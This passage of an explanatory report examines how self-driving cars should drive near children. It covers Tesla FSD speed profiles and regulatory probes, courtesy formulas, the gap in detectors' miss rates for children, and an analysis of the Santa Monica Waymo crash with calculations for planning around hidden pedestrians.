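Discarding all the violations brings the share to 100%, but it changes which situations remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded stop signs have cross traffic, and 90 of those drivers stop fully. At the other 900 the junction is empty, and only 18 drivers stop. The filter leaves 108 examples, 90 of them with cross traffic. The network gets very little practice at stopping when there is no obvious reason to, which is what it most needs to learn. It could easily learn to treat traffic as the reason to stop, the same kind of causal confusion that made Pomerleau's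 van follow a ditch.

A filter also needs to recognise violations. Stop signs are an easy case, because software can compare the speed log with a map. Other violations are harder to find. NHTSA asked Tesla for incidents in which FSD might have broken traffic laws. A keyword search returned so much unrelated material that 8,313 records still needed checking by hand in January 2026, according to Tesla's request for more time, published by NHTSA (2026). Careless driving may not lead to a crash or near miss, so a filter that removes those events would still keep the driver who passed the school at 30 miles per hour.

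Filtering the recordings cannot add good driving that they lack. If no driver in them slows down for the gaps between parked cars, the filter has no good example to keep.

### A choice of habits

The regulator still had concerns after Tesla disabled the rolling stop. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the FSD test software. Fortune (2023) reported that the cars could fail to stop completely or go straight on from a turn-only lane, and that they did not always follow speed limits.

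Tesla later let owners choose between driving habits. Until 2025 they could set a maximum speed for FSD. Version 14 replaced that setting with five speed profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which also affect how often the car overtakes and changes lanes. Owners pay the fine if the car speeds, and IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能* (2026) reports complaints that "Standard" is too fast, that "Mad Max" sometimes stays below the limit, and that the profiles change between updates. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has nevertheless called a maximum-speed setting an "anti pattern", an engineer's term for a tempting but bad solution.

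Tesla describes its Mad Max driver assistance mode as offering "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that NHTSA asked the company about the mode in October 2025 and said the driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic law.

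The agency had already opened a wider investigation that month into about 2.9 million cars, after reports of FSD running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, NHTSA counted 62 complaints. It told Tesla to list every warning FSD gives a driver when it does something that may break a traffic law, and to assess whether an attentive driver could have stepped in. The answers matter because a driver can hardly take responsibility for a violation that the car commits before anyone could react. NHTSA and Tesla were still meeting about the investigation in spring 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

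Nobody in a driverless car can take that responsibility. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars and notes that the evidence is thin: three videos on social media and four incidents, with no crashes. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

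### What passengers want

One argument for profiles is that people should be able to have a car that drives as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu et al., 2017) tested whether people want such a car. Fifteen people drove in a simulator and later returned to ride in simulated automated cars. One car reproduced their own driving, while others were more aggressive or more defensive. The participants tended to prefer a car that was significantly more defensive than they were. They also tended to prefer the style they *believed* was their own, but they thought they drove more defensively than they did. Preferences also varied with the traffic situation, so one setting for the whole drive may be too crude.

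A study of fifteen people in a simulator, with no real risk of injury or of being late, cannot establish what passengers in general want. Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018) found a different pattern in *Driving comfort, enjoyment and acceptance of automated driving*, a simulator study of 20 younger and 20 older drivers. The younger drivers were more comfortable with a style like their own, while the older drivers preferred an unfamiliar style that tended to be faster than their current driving.

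Both studies are evidence against cloning each owner's driving and assuming the owner will like the result. Older drivers, for example, may have slowed down to allow for their own reactions and may not want a machine to drive them that way. There is rougher evidence from real roads, where many Tesla owners say that the wrong speed is a common reason for taking over. But they complain about the car being too slow as well as too fast, and people who are content with their car's speed have little reason to post about it.

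A car's driving style also affects people outside it. A child on the kerb has no say in whether the approaching car is set to Sloth or Mad Max. Passenger comfort is a poor basis for choosing a speed past a school, though it is a reasonable one for choosing between two safe ways to take a bend.

### When caution causes trouble

Copying people is easier to justify when a habit helps drivers coordinate. *Google's Driverless Cars Run Into Problem: Cars With Drivers* (2015), a New York Times article by Richtel and Dougherty, describes a 2009 test in which one of Google's cars could not get through a four-way stop. The car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward.

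The same article describes a Google car that slowed for a pedestrian at a crosswalk in August 2015. Its safety driver then braked as well, and a human-driven car hit the Google car from behind. The driver behind is usually at fault in such a crash, but the people in front can still be injured. A car that brakes where nobody expects it to, or stops fully where everyone else rolls through, creates some risk. That risk is a reason to brake early and smoothly, but it hardly justifies continuing when a pedestrian is on the crosswalk.

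Waymo has moved towards more human driving. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had made its cars more assertive in San Francisco traffic, and quoted a manager who called them "confidently assertive". The evidence is mostly riders' impressions and Waymo's own account, so it does not establish how the change affected safety. That September, police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. How assertive a car should be also depends on what is in its way. Edging round a double-parked van keeps traffic moving, but the car that tried to get round the highway patrol in November 2026 had misjudged why the traffic was slow.

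### Putting a number on give and take

Engineers can build courtesy into a policy without copying any particular driver. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), Sun and colleagues add a term to the car's costs for the trouble that it causes someone else. In one version, the total cost of an action *a* is

$$C(a) = C_{\text{own}}(a) + \lambda\Big[C_{\text{other}}(a) - \min_{a'} C_{\text{other}}(a')\Big]$$

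The bracket compares the other driver's cost with what it would have been if the car had been as helpful as possible, and λ sets the weight given to the difference. Suppose that pulling out round the school queue now would save the car 4 seconds but delay an oncoming driver by 5. With λ = 0.5, the delay counts as 2.5 seconds against the 4 saved, so the car goes. With λ = 1, it counts as 5, so the car waits. In simulation, cars with this term left more room when they merged in front of a person. The term also helped explain drivers' behaviour in recordings of real US traffic.

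Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. It expresses as an angle φ how much weight someone gives to another person's outcome compared with their own:

$$U = \cos(\varphi)\,U_{\text{own}} + \sin(\varphi)\,U_{\text{other}}$$

At 0° a driver is purely selfish, at 45° both people count equally, and at 90° only the other person counts. In the same example, the driver pulls out if 4 cos φ is greater than 5 sin φ, which is true when φ is below about 39°. Schwarting and colleagues' software estimates each driver's angle from how they are driving, then uses it to predict what they will do next. This reduced the error in predicted paths by 25% on recorded motorway traffic. An automated car could use such an estimate to tell a driver who is making room from one who is closing the gap.

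Someone still has to choose λ or φ, because measuring how selfish drivers are does not determine how selfish a car should be. The choice of whom to count matters just as much. A formula that covers only the oncoming driver gives no weight to the children between the parked cars, and if it includes the impatient driver behind, being courteous could mean passing the children faster.

### The case for obeying the law as written

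Europe has been arguing about a similar trade-off over speed. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for supervised use with a setting that let it exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), the stated purpose was to let cars depart from the limit where safety and traffic flow required it. The setting allowed a car to travel at 45 kilometres per hour in a 30 zone, with 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. Tesla then agreed with the German government to cut the maximum to 10%, and RDW approved the change at Tesla's request on 3 November 2026. The setting now also returns to zero whenever the car starts.

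Sweden wants no margin above the speed limit, and a Belgian pedestrian group found the system speeding on 55% of the 30-kilometre-per-hour stretches the group tested, Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) urged governments to reject both the margin and a second function that sets a "contextual" speed. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, explains that this function adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the software cannot reliably determine the limit. EU member states could vote on approval for the whole bloc on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

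The usual defence of keeping up with traffic is that a much slower car provokes overtaking and tailgating. This argument has some force on a motorway but far less on a residential street, where the limit exists largely to protect people who are not in cars. One driver's decision to speed also applies to only one car, while a setting in a driving policy can apply to millions. If enough of those cars match the speed of the traffic around them, they will increasingly be matching each other, and the speed they copy as a human convention will partly result from their own driving.

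A car that strictly follows the law is also easier to audit, and a legislature rather than the manufacturer decides what it may do. Strict compliance fails in some cases, since a car that never crosses a solid line may wait behind the school queue until the parents leave. But a narrow written exception would solve this without permitting whatever most drivers do. For example, the car could be allowed to cross the line at low speed when the oncoming lane is clear.

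Even a useful convention may work only locally. In most of the United States a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City this is illegal unless a sign allows it. A map can store that difference, but unwritten habits are harder to record. In Pittsburgh, drivers waiting at a light often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them as the light turns green. A policy trained there would learn to rely on this courtesy, and if it made the same turn in another city, it could pull out in front of a driver who did not know the custom.

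## How well do machines detect children and other vulnerable road users?

To take extra care around a child, a car's software must detect that something is there, classify it as a child rather than an adult or a bollard, and predict where the child will go next. A car can brake for an obstacle without identifying it, or correctly identify a child on the kerb but wrongly predict that she will stay there.

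Children are harder to detect mainly because they are small. A person's height in a camera image, in pixels, is roughly

$$h = \frac{fH}{d}$$

where *H* is the person's real height, *d* is the distance and *f* describes the lens. With *f* = 1,000, an adult of 1.7 metres standing 20 metres away is 85 pixels tall and a child of 1.1 metres is 55, the same as an adult 31 metres away. If their proportions are similar, the child also covers only about 42% of the adult's area, and a laser scanner gets correspondingly fewer returns from her. Classification is harder because training data contain few children, and prediction because a child may start running with little warning.

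Wheelchair users sit low, have an unusual outline and do not walk, so a network that has learned to recognise people by their legs and stride may detect them poorly. They are also rare in driving datasets. nuScenes, a widely used public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, has more than 200,000 labels for adults, about 2,000 for children and about 500 for wheelchair users. Its standard detection benchmark merges children with adults and ignores wheelchair users, so a system could get a perfect score without detecting a single wheelchair user. Cyclists are far more common in such datasets, but they look narrow from behind and wide from the side. At 20 kilometres per hour they also cover 5.6 metres a second, so an error in predicting their direction soon matters.

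### The gap between children and adults

The best-known measurement of the age gap comes from *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight published detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Four detect many kinds of object and four specialise in pedestrians. The datasets had no age labels, so the researchers labelled 20,115 people, of whom only 591 were children. They left out anyone under 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden.

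A detector draws a box around each person it finds. The researchers counted a person as found if that box matched the labelled one closely enough:

$$\frac{\text{area that the two boxes share}}{\text{total area that they cover}} > 0.5$$

The miss rate is the share of labelled people without such a match. In a revised version of the study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average. This gap of 20 percentage points is almost the same as in the first version, and all eight detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults. The disparity remained even in the more accurate detectors. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 26% of children but only about 5% of adults, so it was five times as likely to miss a child.

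Li, Sarro and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small boxes. The matching rule may account for part of it. If a detector places a box 7 pixels too far to one side of a child 50 pixels tall and 20 wide, the overlap is 0.48 and the child counts as missed. The same error on an adult twice as large gives an overlap of 0.70. Some children counted as missed may therefore have been detected but located imprecisely, which is less dangerous than not being detected.

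The researchers also checked whether the small number of children had distorted the comparison. They cut the number of adults in the test to as little as a fifth of the original, and the gap remained. The gap is therefore unlikely to be a statistical accident, but the test does not show whether training on more children would help, because the detectors stayed the same.

### Skin tone and darkness

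The first version of the paper reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones, a finding reflected in its title. In the revised version, the gap is 0.44 points and not statistically significant.

The original average gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Each missed 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians and around 10% of light-skinned ones, while the other six detectors had an average gap of about a quarter of a percentage point. In the revised results, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss between 2% and 6% of dark-skinned pedestrians at every level of image contrast. Such a large change suggests a fault in their original runs. The first version's finding that the skin-tone gap widens at night also came from these two detectors.

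The original claim should no longer count as evidence of a large gap in detection between skin tones. But the revision does not prove that there is no gap, because the test included only 789 dark-skinned people, all from one dataset.

Detection is clearly worse in the dark for both children and adults. The first version reported an age gap of 22 points by day and 27 at night, but those averages include the general-purpose detectors, whose results later changed. The four pedestrian detectors, whose overall miss rates for children stayed the same, missed 49% of children and 30% of adults by day, and 80% of children and 63% of adults at night. For these detectors, the gap was no wider at night. However, the night images include only about 70 labelled children, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

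### From research detectors to cars on the road

The study tested research software on single camera images, so these figures are not miss rates for robotaxis. Many driverless cars combine cameras with radar and lidar and track people over time. If a detector missed a child in 44% of images and each miss were independent, it would miss her in five images in a row only 1.6% of the time. But misses are not independent, because a child who is small and badly lit in one image is usually still small and badly lit a tenth of a second later. The true figure for five images in a row therefore lies between 1.6% and 44%, and testers can establish it only by testing the whole system.

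Jie Zhang, one of the study's researchers, argued that carmakers probably have the same problem because they usually build on the same open-source systems. She was "quite sure" of this, according to GovTech's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?*, although she noted that manufacturers do not disclose their software. Her argument is a good reason to ask manufacturers for their miss rates by age, but it can't replace those figures.

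Later work has looked beyond age and skin tone. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight detectors, including newer general-purpose ones, and found that their miss rates also depend on a person's pose. This could matter for children, who crouch, climb and bend down to pick things up. It could matter even more for wheelchair users, because few training images show their usual pose.

### The Cruise documents

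The clearest public evidence about children and a deployed driverless fleet comes from internal documents that the news site The Intercept obtained in 2023 from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving division. According to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, the documents showed that the company knew its cars had trouble detecting children but kept the cars on the streets. In one test drive, the software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 miles per hour. Better detection alone would not have prevented that collision, because the failure came later, in prediction, planning or control.

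Cruise told The Intercept that it gave children the highest safety priority. It estimated the risk at one potential collision with a child in 300 million miles of driving. A new fleet has driven too few miles to confirm such a low rate. A fleet that hit a child once every 1.7 million miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of driving 5 million miles without hitting one. Cruise's estimate therefore had to rely on simulation and on assumptions about how often children run into the road. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so the documents describe a system that no longer carries passengers.

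### What child dummies test

Safety organisations run more controlled tests with child dummies, mostly on cars that people drive themselves. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US body, both pull a child-sized dummy out from behind parked vehicles and check whether the car brakes automatically. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) and IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describe the test conditions.

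| | Euro NCAP | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10 | 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h) |
| Light | Day and night | Day only |
| Basis of the score | Maker's predictions, with random checks | Average speed reduction over three runs |

At each speed, Euro NCAP varies where the dummy would hit the front of the car, which gives 18 combinations of speed and impact point by day and 18 at night. The manufacturer predicts the result of each, and a laboratory normally checks five by day and five at night. The child scenario is worth 2.5 of the 20 points for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists.

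Ordinary cars can now pass the easier of these tests. IIHS's *2026 Toyota Venza* reports that the car avoided the child at both test speeds, a rating that applies to the 2024 to 2026 models. IIHS gave 45 models its highest award, Top Safety Pick+, early in 2026 and added four in July (*Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026). The award now requires a "good" pedestrian rating, but that rating combines the child test with tests on adults, so it does not show that all these cars avoided the child.

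The dummies are much more predictable than children. Euro NCAP's "running child" moves at 5 kilometres per hour, an adult's walking pace, and never hesitates or turns back. Its adult cyclist crosses at 10 to 20 kilometres per hour, and none of the protocol's targets is a child cyclist or wheelchair user. Because the tester sets the car's speed in advance, a car gets no credit for approaching the parked vehicles more slowly. The tests measure emergency braking, which is only one part of driving carefully near children.

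### Predicting a sudden crossing

Once software has detected a pedestrian, a prediction network estimates either the path she will take or whether she will cross. Developers train networks that predict crossing on recordings that people have labelled with what each pedestrian did next. As in behavioural cloning, training raises the probability that the network assigns to the recorded action, here crossing or not crossing. Developers score these networks by how often they correctly predict what a pedestrian will do, usually a second or two ahead, and score predicted paths by their distance from the real ones.

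Both scores can hide a complete failure to predict the dangerous cases. Suppose 1,000 children are standing on the kerb outside the school and five run into the road. A network that predicts every child will stay put is right 99.5% of the time. If the five run at 3 metres per second, its predictions for them are wrong by an average of 4.5 metres over the next three seconds, but the average error across all 1,000 children is only about 2 centimetres. A more informative test would measure the share of sudden crossings that the network predicted and its false alarms, separately for children.

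That requires datasets with age labels, and a few exist. JAAD, a collection of short driving clips from York University in Toronto, records each pedestrian's approximate age group, whether they look at the traffic and whether they cross. Li, Sarro and colleagues have also released their age labels, but only for single images, which contain no movement to predict.

There is little direct evidence on how well any system predicts a child's sudden crossing. Such crossings are rare in recordings, and staging them with real children in front of a moving car would be unethical. A dummy on a moving platform gives none of the warnings a driver might notice, such as a ball in the road, a friend waving from the other side or a child letting go of an adult's hand. Some networks also cannot use these warnings. Bansal and colleagues' network, for example, represented other road users as boxes, which leave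 out posture and gaze.

Even a very good predictor could seldom determine that a particular child will run into the road. At best, it might correctly estimate the chance at 1 in 200. The driving policy then has to treat that chance as a reason to slow down, but a planner that prepares only for the most likely outcome would ignore it.

### Should a car classify people by age?

The main argument for classifying people by age is that careful drivers already do it. German traffic law in effect requires it, because drivers must avoid endangering children, older people or people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. A car that cannot tell a seven-year-old from an adult can obey that rule only by treating everyone as a possible child.

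But if extra care depends on the label, a child whom the software takes for an adult loses it. How much this matters depends on how sure the software has to be. Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian is a child, and suppose that failing to take care around a child is *k* times as bad as slowing unnecessarily for an adult. Slowing is then worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

With *k* = 50, the threshold is about 2%. Children made up 2.9% of the people Li, Sarro and colleagues labelled, so on streets like those the car should slow for any pedestrian near its path whose age it cannot determine. The case for slowing is even stronger outside a school. The age label would mostly let the car pass people who are clearly adults a little faster.

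Giving people more room when a classifier labels them as children can also lead to unequal treatment. A short adult would get more room than a tall one, which does little harm. But a tall twelve-year-old might get less than she needs, and so might an adult who is drunk, confused or unable to hear the car. If the classifier made more mistakes with some groups of children than with others, those children would get less protection, even if the detector found everyone equally well. Movement and position are often better reasons for care than age, since an adult stumbling along the kerb needs as much room as a child doing the same.

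People who oppose classification sometimes worry that a car would use age to decide whom to hit. In 2017 a German government ethics commission ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age when an accident is unavoidable. That rule is compatible with the duty to take more care around children, which applies well before a collision becomes unavoidable and doesn't require the car to endanger anyone else. A developer could respect both by making the car's default level of caution high enough for an unrecognised child and using age estimates only to increase it. The car would then drive more slowly near adults, and developers would have to accept this for as long as their software misses or misclassifies many more children than adults.

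## How should a car drive where a child may step out from behind an obstacle?

Even a perfect detector cannot find a child who is fully hidden behind a parked vehicle. The car has to set its speed before it can detect whether anyone is there, and that speed may determine the outcome if a child steps out. After a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, two federal agencies began investigating how a driverless car had set its speed in such a situation.

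### The Santa Monica crash

The most detailed public account is a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to the report, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m., then turned left and drove north along 24th Street with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the oncoming lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, walked towards the front, and crossed the street quickly through the gap between her vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead.

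The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour in a school zone with a limit of 25. It braked but hit her, making contact near its front right headlight. The collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of an adjacent school zone with a limit of 15. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

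Earlier reports described the obstacle differently. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), citing the agency, also mentions several double-parked vehicles. In the NTSB's account, the large SUV was waiting in traffic. Waymo's crash report, in a published copy of the NHTSA (2026) record, likewise places the stopped vehicles in the opposing lane. The difference matters when judging the car's caution, because a child may get out of any vehicle in a queue beside a school at drop-off time.

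The NTSB does not give the speed at impact. Most news reports repeat figures from Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company says its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact. It also says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports that Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, called on Waymo to release the video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged.

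NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 cars. It wants to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and whether it kept to posted speed limits. The NTSB does not report the car's speed in the 15 mph zone. The car could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph with gentle acceleration. In September 2026, the NTSB still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation, and neither agency's account includes a finding on whether 17 mph was too fast.

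### The driver in Waymo's model

The figure of 14 miles per hour depends on an imaginary driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes a driver who, unlike any real person, never gets tired, drunk or distracted.

To estimate how quickly this driver would react, Waymo's researchers first had to decide when to start timing. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell people to brake when a light comes on. Traffic seldom provides such a clear signal, so the researchers start timing at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. For example, a driver expects the car ahead to brake for a red light, but not to brake hard on an otherwise empty road. For a driver who expected nobody to come out of the queue, timing would presumably start when the girl first came into view.

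The researchers then mark a second moment, when the evidence has become unmistakable. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, *R*. They measured it in video of 36 crashes and near-crashes in which an alert driver came up too fast behind another vehicle, and fitted a straight line to the response times:

$$T = 0.63 + 0.47R$$

where both times are in seconds. If the danger becomes obvious at once, the model driver responds after 0.63 seconds. If the evidence builds up over a second, the response takes 1.10 seconds. This fits real driving better than a single reaction time for every situation, but individual drivers still varied widely around the line, and none of the 36 events involved a pedestrian.

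Waymo makes the comparison stricter by using a faster version of this driver when it tests its cars against pedestrians and cyclists. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that the software also simulates three responses (braking, swerving left and swerving right) and keeps the one with the best outcome. A real driver would have to choose one without knowing the result. NIEON is therefore a demanding standard for emergency reactions. However, Waymo's announcement about Santa Monica gives only the result, not the settings used to produce it.

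### What one mile per hour was worth

A simple calculation gives a sense of the difference between the two impact speeds. A car that brakes steadily obeys

$$v^2 = u^2 - 2ad$$

where *u* is its speed when the brakes take effect, *v* is its speed after a further distance *d*, and *a* is the deceleration. Hard braking on a dry road might reach 0.8 g, or about 7.85 metres per second squared. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour then takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes about 1.2. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers the 2-metre difference in 0.27 seconds. The advantage that Waymo claims over its model driver is equivalent to braking about a quarter of a second sooner.

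The same equation shows how much a slower approach could have achieved. If the braking distance stays the same, the highest speed from which the car could have stopped completely is

$$u = \sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

The strength of the braking cancels out, so this result does not depend on the assumed 0.8 g. The result rises only to about 16.2 miles per hour if the car also needed a third of a second to react. At 15 miles per hour, the limit in the zone that ended 12 metres earlier, the car would have stopped with roughly 35 to 70 centimetres to spare.

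A slower approach would have helped a human as well. If the model driver took 0.63 seconds to respond, Waymo's figures imply that the child appeared about 6 metres ahead of the car. A human with that response time would have reacted more slowly than the Waymo car, but could still have stopped in time from about 13 miles per hour, 4 miles per hour below the car's actual speed.

These figures are an illustration and not a reconstruction of the crash. They rest on several assumptions:

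- Waymo's speeds are accurate, and "under 6" means 6.
- Braking reaches full strength immediately, and the human brakes as hard as the car and does not swerve.
- The child appears at the same distance from the car, whatever its speed, and the point of impact stays the same.

The last assumption may understate the benefit of going slower. The girl came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. If the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her without stopping. The 0.27-second estimate is less robust, because it rises to 0.36 seconds if the car brakes at 0.6 g.

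It is harder to work out how much the lower impact speed reduced the danger to her. A car moving at 14 miles per hour has about 5.4 times the kinetic energy of one moving at 6. In 2011, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that the average risk of severe injury for adults reaches 10% at about 16 miles per hour and 25% at about 23. But the estimates used data from crashes in the 1990s and included nobody under 15.

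A child's body meets a lower part of the car than an adult's does, and the injury curves that Waymo used in its tests did not account for age. Kusano and colleagues therefore counted a simulated collision as a serious injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury was at least 1.5% for a child, compared with 10% for other pedestrians. The stricter threshold is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't replace an injury curve for children. The lower speed was certainly better for the girl, but nobody can reliably estimate how much injury it prevented.

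### Reaction and caution

The main objection to Waymo's comparison is that NIEON measures how a driver reacts to a child who has appeared, and leaves out whether the driver should have been more careful beforehand. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, makes this argument in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* He would compare the car with a careful and competent driver, the standard in British law, who adapts to the risks of the situation. He considers a child emerging from among stopped cars at school drop-off an ordinary event that such a driver would expect. He also pointed out to Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

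The model's definition of a response supports him. It times responses from the moment the driver is surprised, so slowing down in anticipation does not count as one. A driver who expected a child to step out would already be going more slowly and would be less surprised when the child did. NIEON's driver is attentive in the sense of looking at the road, but not necessarily in the sense of thinking about what the parked cars may hide.

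Comparing a car with a model driver may also fail to penalise the car for approaching too fast. Kusano and colleagues found that a new version of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions than the old one in one group of pedestrian tests, although it braked earlier and harder. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new version's behaviour changed the time at which the model driver began evasive action, which suggests that the model driver takes over from the car's own approach instead of choosing a speed independently. If so, when a car approaches too fast, the model driver starts from the same excessive speed.

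Waymo has a good reply to part of this criticism. Kusano and colleagues say the test covers only emergencies caused by other road users, and is one of several methods the company uses before it puts cars on the road. Comparing two drivers from the same starting point is a fair way to test reactions, because a difference in approach speed would obscure the result.

Waymo also reports some evidence of caution in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable crashes without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn. In the simulations that reached an emergency, it avoided 75% of collisions and NIEON avoided 62.5%. Waymo ran these simulations itself, however, and they do not show how its cars approach a school queue.

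Koopman also wrote before the NTSB published its account. He contrasted the careful human with a robot that drives at the posted limit, but the car in Santa Monica was going 8 miles per hour below it. The lower speed mattered because, on the assumptions above, a human driving at the limit of 25 miles per hour would have covered more than 6 metres before braking and hit the girl at full speed. Even a car with the Waymo's quicker reactions would have hit her at about 22 miles per hour.

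But this defence relies on approach speed, which Koopman wanted the comparison to include. Although NIEON remains a useful test of reactions, it cannot support Waymo's broader suggestion that the crash showed its driving was safe, because a driver with ordinary reactions and a little more caution might not have hit the child at all.

### Planning for someone who may not be there

A familiar rule for driving with a limited view is to be able to stop within the distance that one can see:

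$$u\tau + \frac{u^2}{2a} \le D$$

Here τ is the delay before braking and *D* is the visible distance. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 0.8 g, a car with 10 metres of visible road can travel at up to about 23 miles per hour. The rule works well in fog or on a blind bend but badly beside a school queue, where the car may have a clear view for 100 metres ahead while the danger is a metre to one side.

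Planning software can deal with hidden areas at the side of the road by imagining the people who might be in them. A cautious version works as follows:

1. The software calculates which areas near the car's path are out of its sensors' view.
2. At the edge of each hidden area, it places an imaginary pedestrian at the point from which someone could reach the car's path soonest.
3. It works out everywhere that this pedestrian could be after each fraction of a second, given an assumed top speed. Engineers call this the reachable set. On open ground, it is a circle that grows with time.
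4. It accepts a plan only if the car could stop before reaching any place where the pedestrian might be, or would already have gone past.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas from Mobileye researchers, also requires care where visibility is limited. The difficulty with any such guarantee is the speed that it allows. Suppose there are *s* metres between the line of stopped cars and the side of the moving car, and that a child emerges at speed *w*. She reaches the car's path after *s*/*w* seconds. If the gap is far enough ahead when she appears, the car can stop. If the gap is very close, the front of the car gets past before she reaches its path. At distances in between, the car can do neither. Those dangerous distances disappear only if

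$$u \le 2a\left(\frac{s}{w} - \tau\right)$$

The table gives the highest speed that satisfies this condition, again with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 0.8 g.

| Room at the side | Child running at 3 m/s | Child walking at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.2 mph | 12.9 mph |
| 1.5 m | 7.0 mph | 24.6 mph |
| 2.0 m | 12.9 mph | 36.3 mph |
| 2.5 m | 18.7 mph | 48.0 mph |

A car that leaves only a metre of room would have to pass at less than walking pace to guarantee that its front could not hit a running child. Each extra half metre lets the car go nearly 6 miles per hour faster. Moving over can therefore be as valuable as slowing down, provided that it doesn't take the car into oncoming traffic or towards another row of parked cars. The table also shows that how fast the car can go depends heavily on the child's assumed running speed, which an engineer has to choose. The guarantee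 doesn't cover a child running into the side of the car.

Moderate caution adds little time to a journey, but the full guarantee adds a great deal. Passing a 60-metre queue at a steady 17 miles per hour takes 7.9 seconds. At 16 it takes half a second longer, and at 13 about 2.4 seconds longer. At the 1.2 miles per hour needed for the full guarantee, it takes nearly two minutes. A car that drove this slowly beside every row of parked cars would be useless as a taxi, and it could tempt drivers behind it to overtake past the same gaps.

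Engineers can reduce this delay by accounting for how likely it is that someone is behind the obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing from 17 to 13 mph beside a 60-metre row of parked cars would prevent one collision in every 100,000 passes. The fleet would spend about 67 hours of extra travel time for each collision it prevented. Outside a school at drop-off time, slowing might prevent one collision in every 1,000 passes, and the extra time would fall to 40 minutes. Most people would probably accept 40 minutes without hesitation, and many would accept 67 hours if the person in the road was likely to be a child.

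A planner that works this way estimates the chance that each hidden area contains someone and updates that estimate with new evidence. An open car door, feet visible beneath a vehicle or a ball rolling into the road should all raise the estimate. So should the time of day and a nearby school. In Santa Monica, according to NHTSA, other children and a crossing guard were nearby, which gave good reason to expect a child even before the girl was visible. The weakness of this approach is that the estimates may be wrong.

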